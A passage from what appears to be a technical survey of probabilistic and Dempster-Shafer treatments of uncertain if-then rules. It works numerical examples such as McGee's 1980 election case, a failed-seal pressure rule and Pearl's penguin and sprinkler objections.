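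Schwarz also describes a proposal that Lewis wrote down in 1969 and abandoned. In this proposal, the rule has the truth conditions of the material implication but presupposes A, and its probability is calculated only over cases where A holds. The rule's probability is therefore again P(B|A), and the later triviality proofs don't apply. Schwarz thinks the proposal could handle both problem sentences, since incompatible presuppositions might cancel out, but nobody has worked out the general rules for how presuppositions combine.

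Three-valued probability can be used to test whether degrees of belief are consistent with one another. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities that language models assign to a statement P, a statement x and "P given x", and checks whether a single distribution over three truth values could produce them all. For every model and subject area, at most 0.21% of the pairs of statements passed this test exactly, though the probabilities typically needed only modest adjustments to pass.

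### McGee's election

McGee (1985), in *A Counterexample to Modus Ponens*, applies modus ponens to a rule that contains another rule, with an example from the 1980 American presidential election. Polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who knew the polls had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will. Modus ponens gives "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will", which they had no reason to believe, because Carter was much more likely than Anderson to beat Reagan.

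McGee gives no numbers, so suppose the probabilities of winning are 0.90 for Reagan, 0.09 for Carter and 0.01 for Anderson. Write A for "a Republican wins", B for "Reagan does not win" and C for "Anderson wins". Then P(A) is 0.91, P(C | A and B) is 1 and P(C | B) is 0.01/0.10 = 0.1.

| Treatment | If A, then if B then C | A | If B then C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material reading (γ = 1) | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
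| γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.836 |
| γ = 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.526 |
| Betting tickets | 0.11 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Three truth values | 1 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

On the material reading, modus ponens works, but the conclusion is probable only because Reagan will probably win. For the intermediate values of γ, the table replaces the nested rule with "if A and B, then C", since Jahn and Scheutz define strengths only for unnested rules. Any γ below 1 then puts the conclusion below the 0.91 that modus ponens should guarantee.

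The betting approach keeps modus ponens by rejecting the major premise. Reagan wins in most of the cases where a Republican wins, and in those cases the inner rule takes its present probability, 0.1, as its value. The nested rule therefore has the value (0.01 + 0.90 × 0.1)/0.91 = 0.11, and the conclusion's probability equals the lower bound, 0.91 × 0.11 = 0.10. The calculation is sound, but the low value of 0.11 is a serious drawback because the premise seems certain to nearly everybody who hears it.

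The three-valued theory accepts both premises and gives up modus ponens for this pattern when the premises are uncertain. Its logic for certain premises requires only that the conclusion also be certain, so the pattern is valid there. For example, if Carter cannot win, then Anderson wins if Reagan doesn't. Its logic for uncertain premises requires the conclusion to be at least as probable as the conjunction of some of the premises, under every assignment of probabilities. The pattern fails this requirement because the conjunction of the premises here has probability 0.91 and the conclusion has 0.10.

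Modus tollens fails in the same way. On the three-valued theory, "It is not the case that if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" has probability 0.9. From this and the nested rule we could infer by modus tollens that no Republican wins, but that has probability 0.09. On the betting approach the usual bound holds, because the major premise is weak and gives a lower bound of only 0.09.

A theorem of McGee's shows why every theory has to give something up. Suppose a conditional obeys modus ponens, is true whenever its consequent follows logically from its antecedent, and obeys exportation, the principle that "if A and B, then C" entails "if A, then if B then C". C follows logically from "not B, or C" together with B, so "if (not B, or C) and B, then C" is true. By exportation, so is "if (not B, or C), then if B then C". Modus ponens then takes us from "not B, or C" to "if B then C", so the conditional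 is no stronger than the material implication. The betting approach avoids this result by dropping exportation, and the three-valued theory by restricting modus ponens.

The material reading also leaves a problem. *From McGee's puzzle to the Lottery Paradox* argues that a slightly modified election story has the same structure as Henry Kyburg's lottery, in which each ticket will almost certainly lose although one must win. On one assumption about how belief depends on probability, rational beliefs are then not closed even under classical modus ponens. For example, if people believe whatever has a probability of at least 0.9, they may believe two material premises with probability 0.9 each but not the conclusion, whose probability can be as low as 0.8.

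Stern and Hartmann (2018), in *Two Sides of Modus Ponens*, regard McGee's cases as genuine in the sense that accepting both premises at a given time puts no general limit on the conclusion at that time. But if we learn the minor premise, because the count shows that a Republican has won, Carter's probability falls to 0 and P(C|B) rises from 0.1 to 1.

A knowledge base that contains nested rules therefore has to distinguish facts it has established from facts that are merely probable. For the latter, the relevant figure is how probable A remains when we suppose B:

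P(C|B) ≥ P(C | A and B) × P(A|B)

In the election, P(A) is 0.91 but P(A|B) is only 0.1, because the main reason to expect a Republican win was that Reagan was likely to win.

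## How is an uncertain rule written as a belief function?

Lewis's proof concerns the probability that a rule is true, whereas a belief function gives the probability that our evidence establishes it. Dubois, Godo and Prade (2023), in *An elementary belief function logic*, credit this idea to Philippe Smets, who noticed that Bel(X) can be read as the probability of fully believing X.

The standard encoding of a rule with strength r has two masses:

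- r on "not A, or B";
- 1 − r on the set of all four cases, meaning that anything is possible.

For the seal rule, these are 0.9 and 0.1. *Belief Functions and Default Reasoning* (2013) encodes default rules the same way, with r just below 1, because this encoding gives the least committed belief function that satisfies the rule.

In this encoding, the expert's rule may stand for a rule that is certain but has a hidden condition, "if n and A, then B" (Wilson, 2013, *Rules, Belief Functions and Default Logic*). The condition n could be a long list of circumstances, such as no backup pump holding the pressure up, that the expert cannot spell out but thinks true with probability 0.9. This rule is logically equivalent to "if n and not-B, then not-A", so not-B supports not-A as strongly as A supports B.

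### The two patterns

For modus ponens, the evidence that the seal has failed puts 0.8 on A and 0.2 on all four cases. Dempster's rule then gives these products:

| | A, 0.8 | all cases, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| "not A, or B", 0.9 | A and B, 0.72 | "not A, or B", 0.18 |
| all cases, 0.1 | A, 0.08 | all cases, 0.02 |

Only the first product implies a pressure drop, so Bel(B) = 0.72. No product implies steady pressure, so Pl(B) = 1.

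For modus tollens, the evidence of steady pressure puts 0.7 on not-B:

| | not-B, 0.7 | all cases, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| "not A, or B", 0.9 | not-A and not-B, 0.63 | "not A, or B", 0.27 |
| all cases, 0.1 | not-B, 0.07 | all cases, 0.03 |

Hence Bel(not-A) = 0.63 and Pl(not-A) = 1. For both modus ponens and modus tollens, the belief in the conclusion is the strength of the rule times the strength of the fact. Wilson describes a way to estimate such beliefs by simulation. In each trial, the computer decides at random whether each piece of evidence is sound, then checks by ordinary logic whether the sound pieces prove the conclusion. For modus ponens, about 72% of trials would prove the conclusion.

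The encoding passes all five tests. Certain premises give the classical conclusions, and both invalid patterns leave the conclusion with belief 0 and plausibility 1. Two premises at 0.99 give a belief of 0.98 in the conclusion. The same rule works for both modus ponens and modus tollens, and B stays between 0 and 1 when the seal has not been inspected.

If we read the strengths in the example as "at least", the probability bounds from earlier are close to these results:

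| | Forwards: B | Backwards: not-A |
|---|---|---|
| Material reading | 0.70 to 1 | 0.60 to 1 |
| Conditional reading | 0.72 to 1 | 0.667 to 1 |
| Belief functions | 0.72 to 1 | 0.63 to 1 |

Dempster's rule gives a different result from the material reading because it assumes independence. Modus ponens needs the evidence for the rule and the evidence for the fact to be sound together. If we know only that they are sound with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are sound is between 0.70 and 0.80. The material reading gives the lower bound, 0.70, while Dempster's rule multiplies the two probabilities and gives 0.72. If one mechanic supplied both the rule and the report on the seal, and is either competent or not, the two would tend to fail together and the right figure would be closer to 0.80.

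The conditional reading also gives 0.72 for modus ponens, but it multiplies P(A) by P(B|A) and needs no assumption of independence. For modus tollens it gives a higher bound, because the rule's exceptions are then a tenth of the failed seals, and few seals can have failed if the pressure is usually steady. On the belief-function reading, by contrast, the evidence for the rule is worthless with probability 0.1 however many seals have failed.

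Independence also matters when a knowledge base contains the same rule twice. If each copy has strength 0.9, Dempster's rule combines them as independent evidence and gives the rule a strength of 0.99, although the second copy adds no information.

### When the two facts conflict

Suppose an inspection indicates a failed seal to degree 0.8 and a gauge indicates steady pressure to degree 0.7. As probabilities, these values are inconsistent with the rule. They require a failed seal with steady pressure in at least half of all cases, so the rule's strength could be at most 0.5 on the material reading and 0.375 on the conditional one. Dempster's rule still gives an answer. Each of the three pieces of evidence is sound or worthless, which makes eight combinations:

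| Rule | Inspection | Gauge | Product | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | sound | sound | 0.504 | contradiction |
| sound | sound | worthless | 0.216 | A and B |
| sound | worthless | sound | 0.126 | not-A and not-B |
| sound | worthless | worthless | 0.054 | "not A, or B" |
| worthless | sound | sound | 0.056 | A and not-B |
| worthless | sound | worthless | 0.024 | A |
| worthless | worthless | sound | 0.014 | not-B |
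| worthless | worthless | worthless | 0.006 | nothing |

The rule discards the contradiction and divides the other products by the remaining 0.496:

- Bel(A) = (0.216 + 0.056 + 0.024)/0.496 ≈ 0.60
- Bel(not-A) = 0.126/0.496 ≈ 0.25
- Bel(B) = 0.216/0.496 ≈ 0.44
- Bel(not-B) = (0.126 + 0.056 + 0.014)/0.496 ≈ 0.40

When the two patterns are combined, modus ponens supports a pressure drop only if the gauge evidence is unreliable, so belief in a drop falls from 0.72 to 0.44. Modus tollens supports a sound seal only if the inspection is unreliable, so belief in a sound seal falls from 0.63 to 0.25. Changing the rule's strength multiplies both beliefs by the same factor, so their ratio, about 1.7, depends only on the odds that each piece of evidence is reliable, which are 4 to 1 for the inspection and 7 to 3 for the gauge.

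The conflict also lowers the probability that the evidence for each premise is sound, from 0.9 to 0.80 for the rule, from 0.8 to 0.60 for the inspection and from 0.7 to 0.40 for the gauge. Wilson justifies the rescaling by arguing that a worthless source gives no information and so should not change the probabilities that the others are sound. If the gauge evidence is worthless, the rule is still sound with probability 0.9 and the inspection with probability 0.8. But when more than half of the product probability falls on contradictory combinations, it would be wiser to look at the seal again than to rely on the 0.60.

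Some rules should not work backwards. Wilson's example is that males typically don't have long beards, from which it would be unreasonable to conclude that somebody with a long beard is female. For such rules, Wilson replaces "not A, or B" with a one-way inference step that lets us deduce B once we know A. With the seal rule in this form, the gauge would still lower belief in a failed seal from 0.80 to 0.60 through the conflict, but belief in a sound seal would stay at 0.

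### Rules with an interval strength

An expert may also want to set an upper limit on a rule's strength, for example by putting the seal rule between 0.9 and 0.95. *Dempster‐shafer approach in propositional logic* (Zhu and Lee, 1993) attaches such intervals to rules. In the reconstruction of this method in *Independence, Conditionality and Structure of Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (Kłopotek, 2018), the lower value becomes the mass on "not A, or B", and 1 minus the upper value becomes the mass on its negation, "A and not-B". The seal rule then has mass 0.9 on "not A, or B", 0.05 on "A and not-B" and the remaining 0.05 on the set of all four cases.

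Because "A and not-B" implies A, doubt about the rule wrongly counts as evidence that the seal has failed. Before anybody inspects the seal, the rule alone gives Bel(A) = 0.05. Ten such rules about different effects of a failed seal, each with an upper value of 0.95, raise the belief that the seal has failed to 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. A bad rule has an even larger effect. Someone who rates "if the seal has failed, the radio goes silent" between 0 and 0.05 puts 0.95 on "the seal has failed and the radio is playing". This is another paradox of material implication, since denying the implication asserts its antecedent.

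We can avoid this by putting the 0.05 on the opposite rule, "not A, or not B". The results are:

| 1 minus the upper value goes to | Bel(A) from the rule alone | Forwards: B | Backwards: not-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and not-B" | 0.05 | 0.72 to 0.95 | 0.63 to 0.95 |
| "not A, or not B" | 0 | 0.72 to 0.96 | 0.63 to 1 |

With a strength of exactly 0.9, the upper values for B would be 0.90 and 0.92, which equal the upper probability bounds on the material and conditional readings, respectively.

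### Conditional embedding

The version with the opposite rule is an instance of Smets's conditional embedding, which builds a belief function about A and B from one that applies only when A is true. Suppose A is "the seal has failed" and B is "the pressure drops", and that, given A, the masses are 0.9 on B, 0.05 on not-B and 0.05 on either. The embedding adds every case in which the seal is sound to each of these sets, so "B" becomes "not A, or B" and "not-B" becomes "not A, or not B".

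The result implies nothing about the seal or the pressure separately, and learning that the seal has failed gives back the original masses. According to *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019), it is the least committed belief function that represents the conditional masses. Other functions also represent them but add information. For example, if we put the 0.9 on "A exactly when B", learning that the seal is sound would give a belief of 0.9 in steady pressure, which is the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

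The embedding also explains why the material and conditional readings, which give different numbers in probability, can agree here. Dempster's rule gives the belief in B after we learn A as

Bel(B|A) = [Bel(not A, or B) − Bel(not-A)] / [1 − Bel(not-A)]

The rule alone gives no belief in not-A, so Bel(B|A) and the belief in "not A, or B" are both 0.9. The two differ in the four-case table from the first section, because 0.5 of the 0.9 there comes from sound seals.

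### Agreement with classical logic

*Non-Monotonic Reasoning Using Dempster's Rule* (Ginsberg, 1984) presents an early system based on ranges like these. *Towards a General-Purpose Belief Maintenance System* (Falkenhainer, 2013) uses Ginsberg's formula for modus ponens, which multiplies the belief in A by the support for the rule to get the belief in B, and by the support against the rule to get the belief in not-B. For the seal this gives 0.72 and 0.04, the same values as conditional embedding.

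Falkenhainer's system applies the formula to exceptions. One rule is that birds fly, with 0.90 for and 0.05 against, and another is that ostriches certainly do not. For a bird known to be an ostrich, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 1 that it cannot fly. When everything is certain, the system behaves like an ordinary program for tracking which beliefs depend on which. But the formula only works forwards, from A to B. Modus tollens would need a link from B back to A, which would create a loop. The system rejects loops because evidence could circulate and reinforce itself.

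Benavoli, Chisci and colleagues (2008), in *Modelling uncertain implication rules in evidence theory*, start from material implication and show that their encoding keeps reflexivity ("if A then A" always holds), transitivity and contrapositivity, which makes it valid to infer "if not-B then not-A" from "if A then B". For a rule with an interval strength, contrapositivity is a reason to put the mass against the rule on "A and not-B", since this statement is the same for the rule and its contrapositive. Conditional embedding instead puts that mass on "not A, or not B" for the original rule and on "A or B" for the contrapositive, so only the lower value of the interval carries over. However, keeping contrapositivity by putting the mass on "A and not-B" treats doubt about the rule as evidence for A.

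Núñez, Scheutz and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Uncertainty in First-Order Logic*, also require "and" and "or" to obey the usual laws of logic, such as "X and X" being equivalent to X, and to give different results. They reject Dempster's rule because it makes "and" and "or" identical. This happens because they apply it to the truth values of the two statements as if both were reports on the same question. The problem does not arise when the rule is applied to the four combinations of true and false for A and B. Independent beliefs of 0.8 in A and 0.9 in B then give 0.72 for "A and B" and 0.98 for "A or B".

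Their alternative takes the lower of the two beliefs and the lower of the two plausibilities for "and", and the higher ones for "or". A rule is then "not A, or B", with

Bel(rule) = the larger of Bel(not-A) and Bel(B)

Pl(rule) = the larger of Pl(not-A) and Pl(B)

Núñez, Murthi and colleagues apply modus ponens by solving these equations for B. Their *Uncertain Logic Processing* (2018) proves that the operations obey the laws they listed and reproduce the truth table when every statement is certain. It also shows that premises with single probabilities give a conclusion with a single probability. But the operations do not fully agree with classical logic when statements are uncertain. If A has probability 0.5, so does "A or not A", which ought to be certain.

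The inferences are also much too strong. In the running example, Bel(not-A) is 0 and the rule's belief is 0.9, so Bel(B) must be 0.9. The belief of 0.8 that the seal has failed makes no difference. Núñez and colleagues accept that, beyond a certain point, more evidence for the antecedent does not affect the conclusion, but the equations give the same 0.9 for a seal that nobody has inspected. The 2013 paper also states modus tollens, and solving the equations backwards gives a belief of 0.9 that the seal is sound, even if nobody has read the gauge. If the belief that the seal is sound is 0.95, the equations have no solution, because the rule's belief would have to be at least 0.95.

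Zhu and Lee's formula for modus ponens has the same weakness:

Bel(B) = [Bel(rule) + Pl(A) − 1] / Pl(A)

It depends on the plausibility of A, not on the belief in it:

| Method | B, with 0.8 evidence of a failed seal | B, with no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.72 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Zhu and Lee | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Núñez and colleagues | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |

Both methods calculate the belief in a rule from the beliefs in A and B, so if there is no belief in not-A, any belief in the rule must come from belief in B. But people usually learn a rule without learning whether its antecedent or its consequent is true, and a mass on "not A, or B" can represent this.

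Kłopotek criticises Zhu and Lee for assuming that A and B are independent, and gives a counterexample in which P(A) is 0.4, P(B) is 0.3 and both hold with probability 0.1. Kłopotek calculates a rule strength of 0.48 from their formulas. If A then becomes nearly certain, the formula gives 0.48 for B, whereas P(B|A) is 0.25. The strength should be 1 − 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72, so the error is even larger than Kłopotek thought. Most of it comes from keeping a material strength after new evidence has changed P(A), rather than from assuming independence. Even with the actual probability of "not A, or B", which is 0.7, the formula gives 0.7 for B when A is certain. The same mistake produced contradictions on the material reading.

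*Data Fusion with Imperfect Implication Rules*, by Heendeni, Premaratne and colleagues, requires agreement with classical logic only when everything is certain. It treats the rule as a conditional belief, using a definition by Fagin and Halpern. For the seal rule, with bounds of 0.9 and 0.95, its formula gives 0.72 to 0.96, the same result as conditional embedding. In its truth table, a rule can be false when its antecedent A is also false, so doubt about the rule is not evidence for A.

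### One set of rules, several answers

In probability theory, P(A), P(B|A) and P(B|not-A) determine the probabilities of all four combinations of A and B. Belief functions need a further assumption, which *Hierarchical Evidence and Belief Functions* (2013) shows with an example about travel expenses. If a workshop accepts Black and Laskey's paper (A), they believe to degree 0.8 that their company will pay for the trip (E). If the workshop rejects it, they believe this to degree 0.5. Their belief in acceptance is 0.3 and in rejection 0.2, which leaves 0.5 uncommitted.

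With acceptance established, belief in payment is 0.8, which contributes 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Rejection contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. In the uncommitted part, the evidence proves payment only if both rules are sound, and the two strengths do not determine how often that happens. Black and Laskey consider three possibilities:

| Assumption about the two rules | Both sound | Bel(E) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (conditional embedding) | 0.40 | 0.54 |
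| Sound together as often as possible | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Sound together as rarely as possible | 0.30 | 0.49 |

Pl(E) is 1 in all three cases. Black and Laskey prefer the second assumption for this example. They argue that if acceptance justifies a belief of 0.8 in payment and rejection justifies 0.5, belief in payment should be at least 0.5 whatever happens to the paper. With no evidence about the paper, conditional embedding gives only 0.40, a result that Judea Pearl also criticised.

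But their preferred method works only when the sets with mass, given each value of A, are nested inside one another, so it can't handle a rule with 0.9 on B and 0.05 on not-B. Conditional embedding works for any masses, which they consider its chief virtue, though they were uneasy about having to judge whether rules are independent. The three methods agree if the knowledge base has no rule for rejection, because that rule's strength is then 0 and the two rules are never sound together. The choice of method therefore doesn't affect the seal example until somebody adds a rule about sound seals.

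Conversely, some belief functions do not separate into a fact and a rule. *Evidential Reasoning with Conditional Belief Functions* (2013) shows that conditional belief functions can always replace joint ones that represent conditional relations. But *An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* points out that not every joint belief function is a combination of a belief function about A and a conditional one. Suppose a single witness, reliable with probability 0.5, reports that the seal has failed (A) and the pressure has dropped (B). The masses are 0.5 on "A and B" and 0.5 on all four cases. The fact would have to be A with mass 0.5, but no independent rule can combine with it to give these masses. The rule could be sound when the evidence for A is worthless, which would leave some mass on "not A, or B", and the masses from the witness's report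 include none there.

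## Do belief-function rules fail in chains, backwards and by cases?

The mass encoding works well for one rule and one fact, but knowledge bases hold many rules, most of them with exceptions. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, argued that the encoding then gives unacceptable answers when it is used to reason by cases, chain rules or apply a rule backwards. Several belief-function researchers replied, and much of their disagreement with Pearl was about what a belief measures.

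Pearl reads Bel(X) as the probability that the evidence is enough to prove X, which can be much lower than the probability that X is true. In a message to a mailing list, Pearl (1999) illustrates this with a school timetable. One teacher has an 80% chance of being unable to work on Mondays and Thursdays, and a colleague wants to know the chance of being forced to teach on Tuesday evening. The belief is the chance that every workable timetable requires the colleague to teach then, and the plausibility is the chance that at least one does. The probability that the colleague actually teaches then also depends on which timetable the school picks.

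### Reasoning by cases

Suppose an old machine often loses pressure even when its seal is intact. An expert gives "if the seal has failed, the pressure drops" a strength of 0.9 and "if the seal is intact, the pressure drops" a strength of 0.8. Nobody has inspected the seal, but one of the two cases must hold, so we would expect a pressure drop to at least degree 0.8, the lower of the two strengths. But the encoding gives Bel(B) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, because the evidence proves a drop only if both rules are sound. Pearl's example has strengths of 0.9 and 0.7 and gives 0.63.

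Dempster's rule is only part of the cause. On the material reading, the rules give probability 0.1 to a failed seal with steady pressure and 0.2 to a sound seal with steady pressure. These cases cannot both occur, so the pressure stays steady with probability 0.3 and drops with probability exactly 0.7. Dempster's rule gives a slightly higher probability of a drop because it allows both rules to be unsound at once.

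The material reading is at least consistent about this. Its strengths are not the probabilities of a drop once we know the state of the seal, as the middle row shows for a seal that has failed with probability 0.5:

| Reading | Seal not inspected | Seal found failed | Seal found sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Material, with P(A) = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Belief functions | 0.72 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

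Only the belief in the last row rises whatever the inspector finds. This breaks what Pearl calls the sandwich principle, which says that if two opposite assumptions give two degrees of belief in a statement, the belief without either assumption should lie between them. Pearl worries that breaking it leads to bad decisions. Suppose the operator of the old machine starts a backup pump when belief in a pressure drop reaches 0.8. At 0.72 the operator would wait, and might then pay for an inspection that leads to the same action whatever its result.

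Belief in a conclusion can also fall as the rules become more detailed. In one of Pearl's examples, a hypothetical database has a rule of strength 0.9 that Muslims avoid pork and one of strength 0.7 that Jews do. If we know only that Joe is a Jew or a Muslim, the belief that he avoids pork is 0.63. If we replace the rule about Jews with separate ones for Orthodox (0.999), Conservative (0.8), Reform (0.4) and unaffiliated Jews (0.2), the belief falls to the product of all five strengths, 0.0575, although even the weakest rule supports the conclusion to degree 0.2.

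Wilson replied that belief should rise when we learn the state of the seal, because we then know more. In Wilson's account, 0.9 and 0.8 are the probabilities that the two rules' hidden conditions are true. If only the condition for failed seals is true, a sound seal may leave the pressure steady. Until we know the seal's state, a drop is guaranteed only when both conditions are true, which has probability 0.72 if they are independent.

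The calculation is correct, but the probability of a drop can be as low as 0.72 only in a strange situation. The seal would have to be sound whenever only the condition for failed seals is true, and failed whenever only the condition for sound seals is true, as when the seal fails exactly when the condition for failed seals is false. It would then fail in 10% of cases, and the pressure would never drop in those cases, although the expert gave that rule a strength of 0.9. If the state of the seal is independent of the hidden conditions, the probability of a drop is at least 0.9a + 0.8(1 − a), where a is P(A), and this is never below 0.8. Wilson's reply therefore changes the meaning of 0.72 to a lower bound that holds however the seal is connected to the rules' exceptions, whereas Pearl wanted to know how strongly to expect a drop.

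Philippe Smets, who defended belief functions in the same exchange, discussed a similar case with three potential killers. Each independently picks a gun with probability 0.2 or a knife with probability 0.8, and we don't know how the killer is chosen from the three. The belief that the killer uses a gun is 0.2³ = 0.008. Smets justified this figure by imagining that someone who prefers knives selects the killer after seeing the weapons. Pearl, in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, asked what belief functions would give if we knew that the killer was selected before the weapons were picked. The sensible answer is 0.2, but to get it we must state that the selection and the weapons are independent.

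Pearl's sandwich example shows why such independence is hard to express. Mary has made a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter guesses which by tossing a fair coin. Paul wins $1,000 if the guess is right. Paul knows nothing about the sandwich, but his probability of winning is 1/2 whichever it is. His belief in winning is nevertheless 0, and it rises to 0.5 once he learns what the sandwich contains. Giving winning, losing, heads and tails a belief of 0.5 each would require every mass to lie on a single combination of coin and sandwich, and that would fix a probability for ham, which Paul does not have.

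Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, rejects the sandwich principle as a general rule, arguing that it is persuasive only within probability theory, and only when we know in advance that we will learn either A or not-A. *How much do you believe*, another reply to Pearl, also holds that a measure of belief need not obey it. But an operator deciding whether to pay for an inspection knows that the result will be "failed" or "sound", so Shafer's restriction doesn't remove the problem there.

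Other respondents pointed out that probability bounds can break the principle too. Pearl answered that the bounds still obey a weaker version, in which the lowest probability of a statement is never below the smaller of its lowest probabilities under the two assumptions. For the old machine, this keeps the lower bound at 0.8.

Shafer also says that we should not use Dempster's rule to combine several belief functions with permanent links between a random process and the question we want to answer. A link is permanent if the random process helps to determine the answer, as it does when we take a known frequency directly as a degree of belief. In Shafer's standard example, by contrast, a witness called Betty says that a tree has fallen on his car, and witnesses like her have been reliable 90% of the time. The other witnesses talked about other things, so the link between Betty's reliability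 and the tree exists only on this occasion.

Under this restriction, we could use the standard encoding for a mechanic's note about one machine, but probably not for two rules whose exceptions have known frequencies. Pearl finds the distinction hard to define and test, but it leads to a conclusion close to his own, that belief functions suit particular items of evidence better than general knowledge. *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions* accepts Pearl's argument under its stated assumptions, but questions whether a degree of belief always needs a meaning independent of how we calculated it.

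### Penguins and sprinklers

The best-known objection concerns exceptions to a general rule. Smets and Hsia (2013), in *Default Reasoning and the Transferable Belief Model*, a paper first presented in 1990, work through it with numbers. Birds fly, with strength 0.9. Penguins don't fly, with strength 0.95. Penguins are certainly birds, and Tweety is a penguin. The two uncertain rules contradict each other when both are sound, which has probability 0.855. Dempster's rule discards this and rescales the remaining 0.145:

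| Sound rules | Product | After rescaling | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the penguin rule | 0.095 | 0.66 | Tweety cannot fly |
| only the bird rule | 0.045 | 0.31 | Tweety flies |
| neither | 0.005 | 0.03 | nothing |

The expected belief that Tweety cannot fly is 0.95, because the penguin rule covers exactly this case. A more reliable bird rule makes the result worse: at a strength of 0.99, the belief that Tweety flies becomes 0.83. Yet penguins are such a small share of all birds that the bird rule could be that reliable even if no penguin flew. Falkenhainer's system avoided this problem with ostriches only because its ostrich rule was certain.

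Pearl attributes the failure to the difference between a general rule and a fact about an individual. In the encoding, "penguins are birds" only rules out that Tweety is a penguin but not a bird. This adds nothing once we know that she is both, and the result would be the same if all birds were penguins. Read as a conditional probability, the rule means that P(bird|penguin) is 1, so adding "Tweety is a bird" to "Tweety is a penguin" cannot change the probability that she flies.

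Chaining can also go wrong without an exception of this kind. A sprinkler makes the ground wet, and wet ground suggests that it has rained. If both rules have strength 0.9, learning that the sprinkler was on gives a belief of 0.81 that it has rained. Similarly, a pressure drop we caused by opening a valve should not count as evidence of a failed seal.

Wilson defends chains of rules as sound if the rules' hidden conditions are independent. They are not independent in the sprinkler example. The hidden condition for "if the ground is wet, it has rained" must include that nobody used a sprinkler, so learning that the sprinkler was on makes the condition false. In the penguin example, Wilson gives the more specific rule priority. The penguin rule keeps its probability of 0.95, and the bird rule can be sound only in the remaining 0.05. The belief that Tweety cannot fly is then 0.95, the belief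 that she flies is 0.045, and 0.005 is uncommitted. This is the right answer, but someone has to notice the conflict and specify which rule has priority.

Smets and Hsia say Dempster's rule doesn't apply because the two rules are not distinct evidence, since a belief about birds in general already involves penguins. In a later paper, Smets blames most of the errors in the literature on the uncritical use of Dempster's rules. Deutsch-McLeish (2013) also proposes a way to combine rules that meets the independence requirement of Dempster's rule and agrees better with probability.

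But the formula that Smets and Hsia cite for combining penguins with other birds has the same problem as reasoning by cases. It multiplies the belief that penguins fly by the belief that other birds fly. The evidence gives a belief of 0 that penguins fly, so the belief that birds in general fly would also be 0, instead of the 0.9 in the example.

Their solution adds a variable for "typical bird". Typical birds certainly fly, a bird is typical with mass 0.9, and penguins are certainly not typical birds. Penguins get a similar variable with mass 0.95. They offer two versions, one whose rules also work backwards and one whose rules work only forwards. In the forward-only version, another variable represents having learned that Tweety is a bird, as distinct from her being one. The two versions give these beliefs:

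| What we learn | Rules that also work backwards | Forward-only rules |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | not a penguin, 0.9 | nothing |
| Tweety is a bird | flies, 0.9; not a penguin, 0.9 | flies, 0.9 |
| Tweety is a penguin | cannot fly, 0.95 | cannot fly, 0.95 |
| Tweety cannot fly | not a bird, 0.9; not a penguin, 0.9 | nothing |

Both versions give the right answer for a penguin, but the first also implies, before we know anything, that Tweety is probably not a penguin. Pearl's rejoinder criticizes the first version for this. Suppose Tim looks like a penguin, and things that look like penguins are penguins with strength 0.9. The belief that Tim is a penguin should be 0.9. But the mass on "typical bird" supports the conclusion that he is not a penguin equally strongly, so after rescaling each conclusion gets 0.47, and the belief that Tim cannot fly is only 0.45.

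*Belief Functions and Default Reasoning* (1995) goes further towards settling the penguin problem while keeping the standard encoding and Dempster's rule. Each rule has strength 1 − ε, where ε is close to 0 but can differ greatly between rules. The paper requires the combined beliefs to respect every rule, so that learning a rule's antecedent makes its consequent nearly certain. In the penguin example, this forces the bird rule's ε to be far larger than the other two. If ε is 0.1 for the bird rule and 0.001 for the penguin rule, the belief that Tweety cannot fly is 0.99.

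"Penguins are birds" now affects the answer, because without it the ε of the bird rule would not have to be larger. Pearl had expected this information to have no effect in any encoding of separate rules as belief functions. With this method, it also follows that penguins have legs because birds do, a conclusion that can't be drawn in System Z, Pearl's method for ranking such rules. Reasoning by cases also works, because the product of two strengths close to 1 is still close to 1.

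However, the expert no longer sets the strengths, since they depend on the whole set of rules. The method only separates what is nearly certain from what is not, so it cannot measure how strongly to expect a pressure drop from a rule of strength 0.9. Two rules for a conclusion also outweigh one against it, because the method treats rules as independent sources. If Quakers and ecologists are pacifists and Republicans are not, the method concludes that someone who is all three is a pacifist. The paper acknowledges that drawing no conclusion might be better here. The sprinkler problem also remains. The method makes rain nearly certain when the sprinkler was on, because nothing in those two rules conflicts with rain.

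### Rules that should not work backwards

The mass encoding applies modus tollens to every rule, whether or not the expert meant the rule to work backwards. Pearl's example has two rules, that intelligent people are popular and that fat people are unpopular. If each rule has strength 0.9 and we learn that Joe is fat, the belief that he is unpopular is 0.9, which is reasonable given the rules. But the encoding then runs the rule about intelligence backwards and gives a belief of 0.81 that Joe is not intelligent, even though the example assumes that weight and intelligence are independent.

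The conditional reading avoids this because learning that Joe is fat can change the strength of the rule about intelligence. That rule describes intelligent people in general and may be much weaker for those who are fat. Dempster's rule keeps the strength at 0.9 because nothing contradicts it.

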